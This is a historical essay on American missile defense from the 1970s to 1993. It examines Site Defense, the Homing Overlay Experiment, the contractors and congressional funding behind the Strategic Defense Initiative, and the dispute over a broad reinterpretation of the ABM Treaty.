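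The Army's missile defense officials really wanted Site Defense, a system designed from the start to protect missile silos. The Army had opened a project office for it in February 1971 and announced a contract for a prototype a year later. McDonnell Douglas, the maker of Spartan, developed the system. It would use smaller radars that would be harder to destroy, a commercial computer and an improved version of Sprint. The basic unit was three radars with about 100 interceptors, and the Army could add units as the Soviet threat grew. One unit would have used up almost the whole treaty allowance, so a larger deployment would have required changing the treaty or leaving it.

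Secretary of Defense Schlesinger asked for $160 million for Site Defense in fiscal 1975, with a prototype to be built at Kwajalein Atoll. The Army agency and its contractor both stood to gain years of work and had his support, but in 1974 Congress banned prototypes and restricted the project to research on components and subsystems. This defeat supports Spinardi's argument better than the closing of Grand Forks does, because the constituency wanted what Congress refused.

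Safeguard's closing can disprove the claim that arms makers always win, but one program can't show that they are usually weak. Safeguard also barely tested Yarmolinsky's prediction. He worried that production would be hard to stop once it started, and the treaty limited production to what one site could use. If the talks had failed and the Army had gone on to equip four or twelve sites, more firms and towns would have had a reason to defend them. The treaty may have been easier to accept partly because it came before the program had gained that support.

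### The research program in Huntsville

Because the treaty did not restrict research, the Army's missile defense organization could continue its work, but with much less money. Total funding was $1.4 billion in fiscal 1972. For fiscal 1975 the Pentagon requested $440 million, a drop of more than two-thirds even before inflation.

The organization also shrank and became more concentrated in Huntsville, Alabama. After Safeguard closed, its manager recommended moving his position and many of the office's functions there from Washington. In December 1976 the Army completed a reorganization that included staff cuts. Marshall told the Senate that for twenty years the main goal had been to develop and deploy a system, but that the Army now had no particular system in view and was doing research "as a hedge against the uncertainties of the future."

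He divided the work into two parts. An advanced technology program looked for new ideas in areas such as sensors and computing, and a systems technology program, which replaced Site Defense, tested whether the promising ones worked together. For this research, Burroughs built a computer that could run 800 million instructions a second, compared with about ten million for Safeguard's. Boeing and Hughes Aircraft worked on heat-sensing telescopes, and Lockheed designed the device that would later ram a warhead.

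The constituency was weaker than those names suggest. Baucom writes that it was difficult to keep contractors interested with research alone, because only production orders were likely to bring appreciable profits. A firm like Boeing or Lockheed had many other things to sell to the Pentagon, so it could take a missile defense study when one was available without fighting very hard for the next.

A budget dispute in 1976 gives some idea of the program's political support. That spring the Senate cut the systems technology program from $118 million to $100 million. Senator James Allen of Alabama, who had voted against the treaty in 1972, objected that the Army had done exactly what Congress asked and was being punished for it, and he criticized his colleagues' tendency to "micro-manage research and development programs". The Senate Appropriations Committee responded by cutting the program further,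 to $75 million. Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements then appealed to the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, and negotiators from the two chambers restored the $25 million.

Allen's state had an obvious stake in the money, so his protest fits the idea of a program constituency, but it failed. The Pentagon's leadership, which had its own reasons to want the research, made the later appeal, and that only restored the budget to the level Allen had complained about.

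Officials' case for the research also relied on the treaty staying in force. Clements warned that the cut would probably leave the United States well behind the Soviet Union in missile defense. Baucom adds the worry that a show of weak resolve might make the Soviets lose interest in the treaty just before the 1977 review. Army officials described their work as a way to discourage Moscow from suddenly abandoning the treaty. The argument was convenient for people who wanted a budget, but it was reasonable, since a country with no missile defense research would be badly placed if its rival left the treaty first.

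By about 1978 the Army was asking for somewhat more. Its program manager told congressional budget analysts that better technology had made a deployment within the treaty's limits worthwhile, which people had previously doubted.

The Air Force was developing a new long-range missile, the MX, and in 1979 the Carter administration decided to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets wouldn't know where to aim. The Army designed a small nuclear-armed interceptor, called Low Altitude Defense and later Sentry, that could move among the shelters too. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned mobile systems, so the United States could not have legally deployed the interceptor in that form.

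Congress lifted its ban on prototypes in 1981, but the Reagan administration rejected the plan to move missiles among shelters. The Army ended Sentry in 1983, which Walker and colleagues attribute to the treaty, limited funding and the decision to put the MX in existing silos. The program office was prepared to design a system that the treaty prohibited when another service's missile created a need for it. But the plan to move the missiles came from outside the missile defense program, and the Army's project lost its purpose when the government abandoned that plan.

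Congressional officials were also pressing the Army to start work on laser weapons in space, according to an October 1978 report. The Army had been studying lasers for use within the atmosphere, and it began to shift toward designs for space. By that account, members of Congress or their staff wanted space lasers before the program office did.

### From nuclear warheads to collision

The most important result of the research at Huntsville was a way to destroy an incoming warhead without a nuclear explosion. Safeguard's interceptors needed nuclear warheads because guidance from the ground could bring them close to a target but could not reliably make them hit it. The warhead on the Spartan interceptor had a yield of more than a megaton, and one worry was that Safeguard's own explosions would blind its radars.

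Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*, traces the change to infrared sensors, which detect heat. A warhead is warm compared with the cold background of space, so an interceptor carrying such a sensor can find the target on its own. The sensor's view also improves as the interceptor gets closer, while a radar on the ground stays hundreds of miles away. At first the Army hoped only to use smaller nuclear warheads on its interceptors. Then, in the early 1970s, a Lockheed study convinced it that an interceptor could steer well enough to hit the target directly. At the speeds involved, the collision would destroy the incoming warhead without any explosive.

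John Walsh, the official whose approval the Army needed, found it hard to believe that an interceptor could hit its target directly. Safeguard's interceptors had not needed to, because their nuclear warheads were lethal at a range of about a mile. Walsh recalled that the proposal was "kind of a hard sell", but he eventually approved flight tests.

The Army first had to show that the sensors could pick out a warhead. In a 1979 test at Kwajalein, an infrared sensor on the ground found and followed a warhead through the debris of its broken-up booster 40% of the time, while radar couldn't find it at all. Between 1978 and 1982 the Army also launched an infrared telescope above the atmosphere five times. The telescope tracked its targets and distinguished warheads from other objects, then came down by parachute for reuse.

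In the collision tests, called the Homing Overlay Experiment, a Minuteman missile carried a mock warhead from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California toward Kwajalein Atoll. A second rocket, built from Minuteman stages, lifted the interceptor from Meck Island in the atoll. Above the atmosphere, a sensor and computer on the second rocket located the target and sent its path to the interceptor, which separated and homed in with its own infrared sensor. Just before impact, the interceptor opened a 13-foot-wide frame of weighted metal ribs, like an umbrella without its cloth, to improve its chance of hitting the target.

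The first three tests missed, but on 10 June 1984 the fourth hit its target more than 100 miles above the Pacific. "We tried to hit a bullet with a bullet and it worked," said Amoretta Hoeber, a senior Army official. One hit in four attempts, against a single mock warhead that the Americans had launched themselves, showed that collision was possible but was weak evidence of how such interceptors would perform against hundreds of warheads mixed with decoys.

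### What the research kept alive

President Reagan announced a much larger missile defense effort in March 1983, almost fifteen months before the Huntsville program's successful collision, so that success can't have led to his decision. If the program's earlier work made the decision possible, its supporters could still claim to have influenced the treaty's fate by keeping that work going through the lean years.

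The earlier research had not created an obvious case for deployment either. A commission that Reagan appointed to decide where to put the MX missile reported in April 1983, weeks after his speech. It praised the Army's technology center but found that no ABM technology was practical, cheap, durable and effective enough to take beyond technology development. The research program may still have helped by giving officials and advocates some reason to think that defense was improving, but that is a much weaker influence than having a system ready and a group of companies lobbying to build it.

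Sources also disagree about how Reagan's decision affected the Huntsville organization. Spinardi argues that the new program pushed it aside because the program favored weapons in space, while Huntsville worked mainly on ground-launched interceptors. The Eagle (2007), an Army publication with some reason to emphasize its own command's role, reports that by 1984 the command led most of the new program's projects. The two accounts may both be right, since an organization could have plenty of projects and still lose control of the overall direction. The Eagle lists several ground-based interceptors, radars and lasers under the Army, while the Air Force had the space-based interceptor.

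On balance, the research of the 1970s preserved a technical option better than it preserved a powerful constituency. Destroying warheads by collision became the basis of American missile defense after 1991, when ground-based interceptors came back into favor. The surviving constituency consisted of a research office, a group of contractors with other business, and at least one senator willing to defend the research budget, but it could not persuade Congress to allow a prototype between 1974 and 1981.

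## How the Strategic Defense Initiative gained contractors and allies, 1983–1993

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would look for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". According to Spinardi, nobody was more surprised than the missile defense experts in Huntsville. The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), paid hundreds of companies, laboratories and universities. Nearly all of them joined after Reagan had decided to pursue missile defense, so whatever influence they had came mostly after that decision.

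### Who asked for SDI

Reagan was interested in missile defense before he became president. In July 1979 he visited the North American Aerospace Defense Command's headquarters in Colorado, which watches for incoming missiles, and asked what it could do about one heading for an American city. The commander replied that it could only warn the city's officials. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, recount that an aide, Martin Anderson, then drafted a memorandum proposing a "protective missile system". Another adviser, Michael Deaver, kept the idea out of the 1980 campaign because he feared it would make Reagan look too hawkish.

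Daniel Graham, a retired Army general, founded the group High Frontier in 1981 to campaign for interceptors in orbit. He said the country could build them from existing technology for about $24 billion. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency reviewed the plan, estimated that it would cost $200 billion to $300 billion, and thought the system would fail against the missiles the Soviets already had. But four businessmen from Reagan's informal circle of advisers, including the brewer Joseph Coors, contributed to High Frontier and could take their case directly to the president.

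On 8 January 1982, three of the four went to the White House with the physicist Edward Teller and urged Reagan to start a missile defense program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Nobody at the meeting asked whether such a defense would be compatible with the ABM Treaty.

Teller is hard to classify. He was a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where his protégés were working on a laser that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams of X-rays. In September 1982 he met with Reagan again and lobbied for more support for the laser. This is the clearest case of someone with ties to a program asking the president to expand it before the speech. But Teller had been calling for missile defenses since at least 1962 and had opposed the ABM Treaty on principle, so he would probably have lobbied for a defense even if Livermore had nothing to gain.

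The Joint Chiefs of Staff were worried because Congress had rejected the administration's plans for basing the MX missile. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, suggested that new technology might provide a defense against Soviet ICBMs. The chiefs discussed this with Reagan in December 1982 and again on 11 February 1983. Robert McFarlane, then the deputy national security adviser, later told a House committee that the chiefs had been talking about protecting missiles and that Reagan had changed the goal to protecting people. Reagan still cited the chiefs' advice in his speech announcing the initiative.

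McFarlane's staff prepared the proposal in secret. The strategy, he said, was "to skirt Congress, the bureaucracy, and the media." Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's most senior technologist, learned of the decision nine hours before the broadcast. Contractors normally sell new weapons by working up through officials like DeLauer, so the secrecy also shut out their usual lobbying.

Lakoff and York found "little if any evidence" that contractors were promoting a new defense program before the speech, though they mention some early support among researchers at defense firms. They wrote only a few years later, and more evidence could have emerged since. But York had opposed Safeguard, and both men considered SDI a serious mistake, so they had no motive to protect the firms. Votes in 1982 also suggest that the industry was weak. The Senate voted 91 to 3 for more laser research at the urging of Malcolm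 Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, but that same year both chambers refused $350 million that the Pentagon had requested for ABM research. A powerful missile defense lobby would presumably have protected that money first.

### Contracts after the decision

In 1984 the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) under Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who had directed the space shuttle program. According to Lakoff and York, the SDIO deliberately widened its base of support. It invited proposals from hundreds of industrial laboratories and sent its contracts through new offices in the armed services, which gave a network of officers a career interest in the program. A separate office courted university researchers, partly to reduce opposition on campuses. Contractors sent 1,200 representatives to the first classified briefing.

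Some outside advocates had planned to make SDI hard to cancel. An unsigned 1984 strategy paper from either High Frontier or the Heritage Foundation proposed starting deployment in Reagan's second term, by which time the program should have enough momentum that it "could not be turned off by a replacement or successor Democratic administration". Opponents also expected the program to become hard to stop. Hartung and Nimroody (1985), in *'Star wars': the time to stop it is now*, urged Congress to cut the budget before SDI "takes on an economic and institutional life of its own."

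Both were researchers at the Council on Economic Priorities, a New York organization that often criticized Pentagon spending and counted many of the SDI contracts. John Pike, the space specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, also tracked them. Lakoff and York, who drew heavily on both groups' work, report that SDI awarded 2,210 contracts to 510 organizations in its first three years. Private companies received almost three-quarters of the money, and federally funded research centers such as Livermore received about 20%. Universities got 2.7%, government agencies 2.3% and foreign contractors 0.4%.

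By the council's count, California received 45% of the prime contracts awarded in those first two fiscal years, 1983 and 1984. Washington had 22%, Texas 13% and Alabama 10%, which left only a tenth for everywhere else. Ten companies received 87%, led by Boeing with 22.4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*. Lakoff and York give the top ten firms only 53.1% over a longer period. Their figure is a share of all SDI awards, probably including those to the laboratories, so the money may not have spread out as much as the two numbers suggest. Boeing's prime contract total also includes money it passed on to subcontractors in other states.

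A later study by the council, reported in *SDI funding called pork barrel politics* (Black, 1986), found that more than 90% of the contracts from fiscal 1985 and 1986 went to states with a senator on one of the two committees that controlled SDI's money. This is limited evidence that the committees influenced the awards. California had the largest share in the earlier count, and its senator Pete Wilson sat on the Armed Services Committee, so his seat alone could account for a large part of the total. Boeing was in Seattle and the Army's missile office was in Huntsville long before 1983. Senators from states with defense industries also tend to seek seats on defense committees, so the contracts could have gone to the same places even if the committees had played no part in awarding them.

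How much SDI mattered to a contractor depended mostly on the contractor's size. General Motors, which had just bought Hughes Aircraft, was the second-largest SDI contractor, yet the program accounted for less than 0.1% of its sales. Sparta, a small firm whose president had served on the committee that planned SDI research, increased its sales by nearly 1,600% between 1981 and 1985, largely because of the program. Nearly half the firms that depended heavily on SDI research were in Huntsville. SDI made up about 12% of the budget at Livermore and Los Alamos by 1985.

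The larger firms were interested mainly in the work that might follow the research. CNN Money (1985) reported that Boeing lost its bid for a $1 million study contract and then won one worth $289 million. A Pentagon official called the competition a "horse race" for "those who get there first with the most," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contractors See Stellar Profits in 'Star Wars' Research*. SDIO reduced the number of competitors at each stage and gave the remaining firms larger contracts. Estimates of the cost of full deployment ranged from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than a trillion.

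The Strategic Defense Initiative gave the defense constituency a reason it had lacked in the 1970s to want the ABM Treaty changed, because no company could sell the government a working set of space weapons under the existing treaty.

SDIO also hired some of these companies to judge whether missile defense was feasible, which the council criticized as a conflict of interest. A firm in that position could help the program without lobbying anyone. The risk was evident at Livermore, where Roy Woodruff, who ran defense programs, resigned the post in 1985 and complained that Teller and a colleague were giving senior officials an overly optimistic picture of the X-ray laser. Congress's General Accounting Office later found that some of Woodruff's own statements had been just as optimistic.

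### Donations, universities and allies

The council used Federal Election Commission data to add up donations from the political action committees of 19 SDI contractors. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* reported that they gave a total of $6 million to members of Congress who supported the program. Lockheed gave the most, $586,941 over the three years to March 1986. Dan Quayle of Indiana, who chaired an Armed Services subcommittee, received $43,700 in fifteen months, and William Dickinson of Alabama, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee for military research, received $32,750.

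The council treated all these donations as SDI money, but the same companies had much other business before Congress. Rockwell, the second-largest donor, was also building the B-1 bomber. The senator who received the most, Bob Packwood of Oregon, chaired the Finance Committee, which writes tax law and doesn't award defense money. Senators who took the donations supported SDI 86% of the time in three votes on budget cuts, and House members who took them voted for more funding 77% of the time. Those rates are hard to interpret without the rates for members who received nothing.

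Universities were a small and divided part of the constituency. SDI funded work on 81 campuses, but about 6,500 faculty members and graduate students pledged to refuse its money, including most of the faculty in the twenty leading physics departments. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, told a reporter that professors who criticized the Defense Department were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was free not to fund them. The Defense Department said he was speaking for himself.

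Allied governments got less than they had hoped for. Britain's defense secretary had talked of $1.5 billion in contracts, but by March 1987 British firms had won only $34 million. A House of Commons committee concluded that the best reason to stay involved was to keep up with technology that might one day threaten Britain's own nuclear deterrent. Despite the contracts, the committee also warned against loosening the ABM Treaty. In 1990 the GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* put Israel's contracts at $141.7 million, the largest amount for any foreign country, while Britain had the greatest number, 36.

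### What Congress paid for

Congress appropriated almost $1.4 billion for SDI in fiscal 1985. The administration then asked for much more each year, and Congress repeatedly refused to give it the full amount.

| Fiscal year | Request | Action in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $3.7 billion | House debated $2.5 billion and a further cut to $2.1 billion |
| 1987 | $4.8 billion | Cut to $3.5 billion |
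| 1988 | $5.8 billion | Senate approved $4.5 billion, House $3.12 billion |
| 1989 | About $5 billion | House voted for $3.5 billion |

The 1987 figures come from Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, and those for 1988 from Kaman, Loprest and colleagues (1989), in *SDI and the Lawyers*. (Scribner gives a lower request for 1988, $5.4 billion.)

The House made some of the cuts on the floor. On 12 August 1986 members voted 239 to 176 to reduce the Pentagon's share of the program from $3.4 billion to $2.85 billion, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 739*. In May 1988 they voted 223 to 195 for the $3.5 billion in the table. That was $600 million less than the House Armed Services Committee had recommended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. The parochial hypothesis would predict that the committee would support more funding than the full House, since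 its members had the most to do with contractors.

Although Congress was cutting funding requests, the program was still growing. Spinardi reports that spending on missile defense research tripled within three years. Contractors may have contributed to this growth, but SDI also had the support of a popular president. Reagan had made it his own cause and ordered officials to protect it from the automatic budget cuts of the 1985 deficit law. Lakoff and York think many members of Congress found it safest to approve some research, keep the total below the request and insist that the program obey the ABM Treaty.

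In 1985 Congress also wrote two conditions for deployment into law. The president would have to certify that a defense could survive an attack on itself, and that maintaining it would cost less than the extra missiles and countermeasures needed to defeat it. SDIO accepted these conditions, then tried to soften them. Its 1986 annual report omitted them and proposed easier ones, replacing the cost comparison with "affordability", which did not account for how cheaply the Soviets might respond. The program office was clearly defending its own future, but it was trying to loosen an American law, which was a separate obstacle from the treaty.

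### The push to deploy early

By late 1986 SDI's supporters feared they were running out of time. The American Institute of Physics (1987) reported that few of the program's supporters or opponents expected it to survive Reagan's presidency, at least in its existing form. Its supporters in Congress thought the Democrats would avoid attacking SDI directly and instead keep its budget low until a new president could end it. Senator Wallop and Representative Jack Kemp of New York wrote to Reagan that waiting five to seven years to decide on deployment would leave the United States in a "no-win position". Gerold Yonas, SDIO's former chief scientist, said that Congress wouldn't fund the program unless its backers were serious, but that they couldn't be serious without the funding.

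Deployment offered a way to protect the program from gradual cuts. A research program can shrink a little every year without attracting much notice, but a decision to deploy brings production contracts, sites and schedules that make a program harder to cut. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization began moving money from lasers and other long-term research to interceptors that it might have ready in the 1990s.

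In early 1987 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger promoted a first phase of deployment that combined ground-launched and satellite-based interceptors. The ground-launched interceptor, Lockheed's ERIS, followed from the Homing Overlay Experiment and would collide with warheads in space. The satellite-based interceptors would strike Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, before the missiles released their warheads and decoys. Spinardi writes that the plan was meant to satisfy supporters of early deployment and to entrench the program while it still had support.

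The proposed system fell far short of what Reagan had promised. Even the Pentagon aimed to stop only 30% of a Soviet attack. In March 1987, staff members for Democratic senators who opposed SDI reviewed the near-term system and estimated that it would stop no more than 16% of the warheads. Cost estimates for the first phase ran as high as $150 billion, and a Pentagon review panel concluded that none of them was reliable.

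In 1986 Weinberger turned down proposals to deploy ERIS by itself because he wanted interceptors in space. Deploying ERIS alone could have been legal under the treaty if the scale was small enough. The political leadership therefore preferred the version that broke the treaty, though Huntsville and Lockheed would have had work from ERIS alone. Congressional supporters were also pressing the administration to loosen its reading of the treaty so that SDIO could test weapons in space.

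The early-deployment plan divided the people working on SDI, which suggests that its contractors and scientists were not a single lobby for deployment. Researchers told the Senate staff that the schedule was damaging their work, and a senior scientist at Livermore said SDI was becoming "a series of sleazy stunts." Louis Marquet, SDIO's technical director, said publicly that by the time the first interceptors were in orbit, the Soviets could have missiles that finished their boost phase too quickly for the interceptors to reach them.

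The Joint Chiefs had supported Reagan's speech, but they also worried that deployment would take money from the armed services' other programs. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, tried to make SDI go through the same purchasing reviews as any other weapon. In July 1987 a Pentagon board recommended further development of the first phase, which then stalled because nobody could produce a convincing plan for building it. Contractors had mixed interests as well. With the B-1 bomber and the MX nearly finished, SDI could replace some of their lost work, but its funding might come from another program in which the same firm had a larger share.

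### Brilliant Pebbles and the search for a new purpose

The cost of putting heavy satellites into orbit was one of the first phase's worst problems. To reduce it, Teller and his Livermore colleague Lowell Wood proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a system of much smaller and lighter interceptors in space. Teller had once told Congress that battle stations in orbit were "much too vulnerable", but many small interceptors would be harder to destroy than a few large stations. Livermore took up the plan as the X-ray laser was failing. The laser had looked steadily worse in tests, and some of its earlier success turned out to have come from faulty measurements.

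Abrahamson endorsed Brilliant Pebbles in February 1989 in his final report as director. He claimed that SDIO could prove the technology in two years and deploy it three years later, with a first phase costing at most about $25 billion. The next month, the new secretary of defense, Richard Cheney, told SDIO to concentrate on Brilliant Pebbles. The project gave the laboratory new work and SDIO a cheaper route to deployment around the time that Reagan, who had protected both, left office.

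President George H. W. Bush did not share Reagan's faith in missile defense, and the Soviet Union, the threat SDI was meant to counter, was falling apart. Yet his administration continued to fund SDI at about the same level. In January 1991 SDIO presented a new plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, with Brilliant Pebbles as its space-based part. The system was meant to stop up to a hundred missiles launched by accident, by terrorists or by a small nuclear power. Spinardi writes that the Pentagon and the CIA apparently doubted these reasons for deployment.

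SDI's survival at this point is better evidence of institutional momentum than anything from 1983, because the program had kept its budget even though its main weapon, goal and enemy had all changed within a few years. Momentum was probably not the only cause, since Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War soon gave many members of Congress their own reason to want defenses. Later in 1991, Congress still removed Brilliant Pebbles, the part of the program that conflicted most clearly with the treaty, from the deployment plan, and the treaty was a major obstacle to restoring it.

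### The new name and the old budget

In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's secretary of defense, announced the end of the era of "Star Wars," the press's nickname for SDI. The administration renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to ground-based and theater defenses. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that about a third of all SDI spending had gone to contractors in California, and that economists there feared the loss of more than $1 billion a year in contracts and thousands of jobs.

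Missile defense kept most of its funding. In a 1996 Mother Jones article, *The Force is with her*, John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists put spending on it at nearly $4 billion in the previous year. That was more than the $3.5 billion Congress had approved for fiscal 1987, though less after inflation. Congress had also begun giving missile defense more than the Pentagon requested, adding $1 billion that year.

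Pike blamed the contractors' donations. His main example was Jane Harman, a Democrat whose California district had the country's largest concentration of defense contractors. She usually voted with her party on domestic issues but strongly supported missile defense, and Northrop Grumman and McDonnell Douglas had each given her $10,000 in the 1995–96 election cycle. Jobs in her district would explain her position at least as well as the donations. But local jobs can't explain why Congress as a whole went from cutting the president's requests to adding to them, since most members didn't represent districts like hers.

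## The dispute over reinterpreting the treaty, 1985–1993

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had planned its research to fit the ABM Treaty. But the research was leading toward weapons in orbit, which Article V forbade both countries even to test. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, by then Reagan's national security adviser, offered a reading of the treaty on *Meet the Press* that would allow such tests. He said the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of defenses using new physical concepts and ruled out only their deployment. Until then, American officials had told Congress and the allies that Article V covered new technologies too.

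The argument he started lasted until 1993. Much of it was about one adverb and a side document, but its outcome would determine whether the United States could test a working space weapon without first withdrawing from the treaty.

### Sofaer's case for the broad interpretation

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge, made the fullest legal argument for McFarlane's position. He treated Article II's list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which follows the words "currently consisting of", as part of the definition of an ABM system. On his reading, a weapon is an ABM system only if it counters strategic missiles and also consists of the kinds of components that existed in 1972. A laser that could shoot down missiles would fall outside that definition because it isn't an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar.

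If a laser falls outside the definition in Article II, Article V's ban on space-based systems doesn't apply to it. That leaves only Agreed Statement D, which restricts the deployment of new technologies but not their development or testing. Sofaer concluded that each country could develop and test new technology anywhere, including in orbit. He also thought Statement D supported him, because if the treaty's articles already covered future systems, they would have banned deploying them, and the negotiators would have had no reason to write the statement.

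All of this depends on the first step, and Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, thought Sofaer was clearly wrong about it. In ordinary English, a phrase like "currently consisting of" after a comma describes a thing without limiting what counts as one. John Rhinelander, former legal adviser to the American delegation, pointed out that "currently" would be unnecessary unless the negotiators expected other components later.

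Statement D is a bigger problem for Sofaer. It refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", so it uses the term "ABM system" for things not on the 1972 list. It also has a purpose under the narrow interpretation, because Article V leaves both countries free to develop and test a fixed, land-based laser, and Statement D sets out what they must do before deploying one.

Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, was less certain. He noted that the negotiators could easily have written that the definition covered systems using "current or new" principles, and he found Rhinelander's explanation of their wording unpersuasive. He still thought the text probably favored the narrow interpretation, because a permanent treaty meant to help end the arms race could hardly do so if it covered only 1972 technology. That seems a fair reading of the text, though it leaves enough doubt that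 a careful lawyer would want other evidence.

### Nunn's answer

Sam Nunn of Georgia, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the evidence himself. In March 1987 he gave three Senate speeches on what officials had told senators in 1972, how the two countries had behaved since, and what the classified negotiating record contained.

The negotiating record was the administration's strongest evidence. The Americans had asked for a ban on any future device that could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. The Soviets resisted, and Statement D was the compromise. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan and Shultz on arms control, described the American attempt in a secret memorandum, writing that "in that, we failed". He was not writing to persuade the public, so the memorandum probably reflects what he believed.

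Nunn read the same record and concluded that it did not support Sofaer's interpretation. In *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, De Tar (1988) used formerly classified parts of the record and also found that both governments had meant the treaty to cover future systems. Rhinelander argued that in 1972 the Soviets were good at building existing defenses in large numbers, while the Americans were better placed to invent new ones. He thought it absurd that Moscow would accept a permanent ban on what it did best and leave its rival free to develop and test the alternatives.

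The administration's case was weaker on how the parties had applied the treaty after signing it. In May 1985, five months before McFarlane's broadcast, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission had explained the treaty to the Soviets in a way that could badly damage the new interpretation. White House staff found the statement only later, and warned Reagan that under international law such practice ranks alongside a treaty's text and above its negotiating record. At a White House meeting on 3 February 1987, Secretary of Defense Weinberger dismissed the remarks as "loose conversation" and said the representative "should be retired."

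Nunn relied most heavily on what the Senate had heard before it approved the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. Shultz conceded to Reagan that Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense in 1972, had described the narrow interpretation when senators asked. Weinberger replied that Laird had meant only traditional technologies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint of James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, that it would stop the United States from testing a laser in space.

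Sofaer's side also answered on constitutional grounds that only the treaty the Soviets had accepted was binding, whatever the Senate thought it was approving. Harbour saw that this argument raised a basic question about the Senate's power over treaties, since a president could describe a treaty one way to senators and another way to the foreign government.

### A laser in orbit

Suppose SDI's researchers build a laser powerful enough to destroy a missile, put it in orbit and fire it at a rocket launched from the ground, with no plans to build a second laser.

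Under the narrow interpretation, the laser is an ABM component because it does an interceptor's job, and Article V forbids the test because the laser is in space. The researchers could still work on the laser in a laboratory, fire it at full power from a fixed site at an agreed test range, or orbit a laser too weak to do that job.

Under the broad interpretation, the laser isn't on the 1972 list, so Article V doesn't apply. The researchers can run the test at full power with the sensors that would aim the laser in a real defense. The United States still couldn't deploy the laser without an agreement with the Soviets.

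In practice, the two interpretations differ over full-strength tests of new technology anywhere other than a fixed site on land. Reagan's staff explained why that mattered in a paper printed with Foreign Relations of the United States' *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), the declassified record of the February meeting. Under the narrow interpretation, a future president would have to either leave the treaty just to run a full test or decide to deploy a defense that nobody had tested as a whole. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, compared the second choice to buying a car that nobody had assembled and driven.

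### The announcement and the retreat

According to Irish, the reinterpretation came from the office of Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense. Perle was one of the two young analysts who had supplied material to Senator Jackson before the 1969 vote. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner who welcomed the change, also began her account at the Pentagon. She wrote in *Gerard Smith's Efforts to Rewrite the ABM Treaty* that Pentagon lawyers produced a 19-page report, after which the State Department asked its own legal adviser to study the treaty.

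On 4 October 1985 a group of senior officials under McFarlane privately adopted the new interpretation. He announced it two days later, which surprised Secretary of State Shultz, among others. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, said it would make the treaty "a dead letter", and several NATO governments objected.

Reagan met his advisers on 11 October. Irish repeats a description of the meeting as "knock down, drag out" and reports that Shultz hinted he might resign. Reagan issued a compromise that day in a directive, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). It called the broad interpretation "fully justified" but declared the question moot, because SDI would continue under its existing plan. Shultz announced the decision on 14 October.

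Reagan's promise held only as long as the program received "the support needed", which meant money from Congress. Irish noted that in an official statement soon afterward, the administration threatened more openly to turn to the broad interpretation if Congress did not approve the funds. In mid-October the Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted Perle as saying that "it remains to be seen" which interpretation would govern later parts of SDI.

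The Soviets also objected. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, called the new interpretation "deliberate deceit" and said that Article V banned space-based systems whether their technology was old or new. Reagan's staff admitted in private that the two governments had switched positions. Before 1985 the Americans had argued for the narrow interpretation, and most officials believed the Soviets had resisted it.

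### Krasnoyarsk and the case for a freer hand

Supporters of the reinterpretation had a better argument from Soviet behavior than from the treaty's wording. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviets building a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outward, but this one was deep inland and faced across Soviet territory, so it could have helped guide a nationwide defense.

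Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use that another side document, Agreed Statement F, permits. Nitze pointed out in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, written the day after McFarlane's broadcast, that Statement F contains no qualification, so the American charge depended on reading it in light of the treaty's overall purpose. The Pentagon wanted to read Statement D apart from that purpose. If the Soviets read Statement F the same way, their defense of the radar would be stronger.

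The Reagan administration was right that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted this in 1989, and Moscow promised to dismantle the radar. A violation can give the other party a reason to retaliate or withdraw, but it does not change what the treaty's text meant in 1972. Reagan could have responded to the radar as a breach, and his government considered doing so for the treaty's third five-year review. *National Security Decision Directive 312*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, called for an assessment of possible American responses if Moscow refused to correct its violations.

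Reagan's staff also argued that the narrow interpretation restricted the American program more than the Soviet one. The Soviets could protect their leaders and selected forces with bunkers, which the treaty did not limit, and with fixed, ground-based defenses, which either interpretation allowed them to develop using new technology. The Americans wanted to defend cities and were counting on space-based weapons to do it. *Soviet Strategic Defense Programs* (1985), a booklet the Departments of Defense and State released the same month as McFarlane's announcement, helped publicize the Soviet effort. The imbalance was real, but it came from a ban on space weapons that American negotiators had wanted before anyone was planning SDI.

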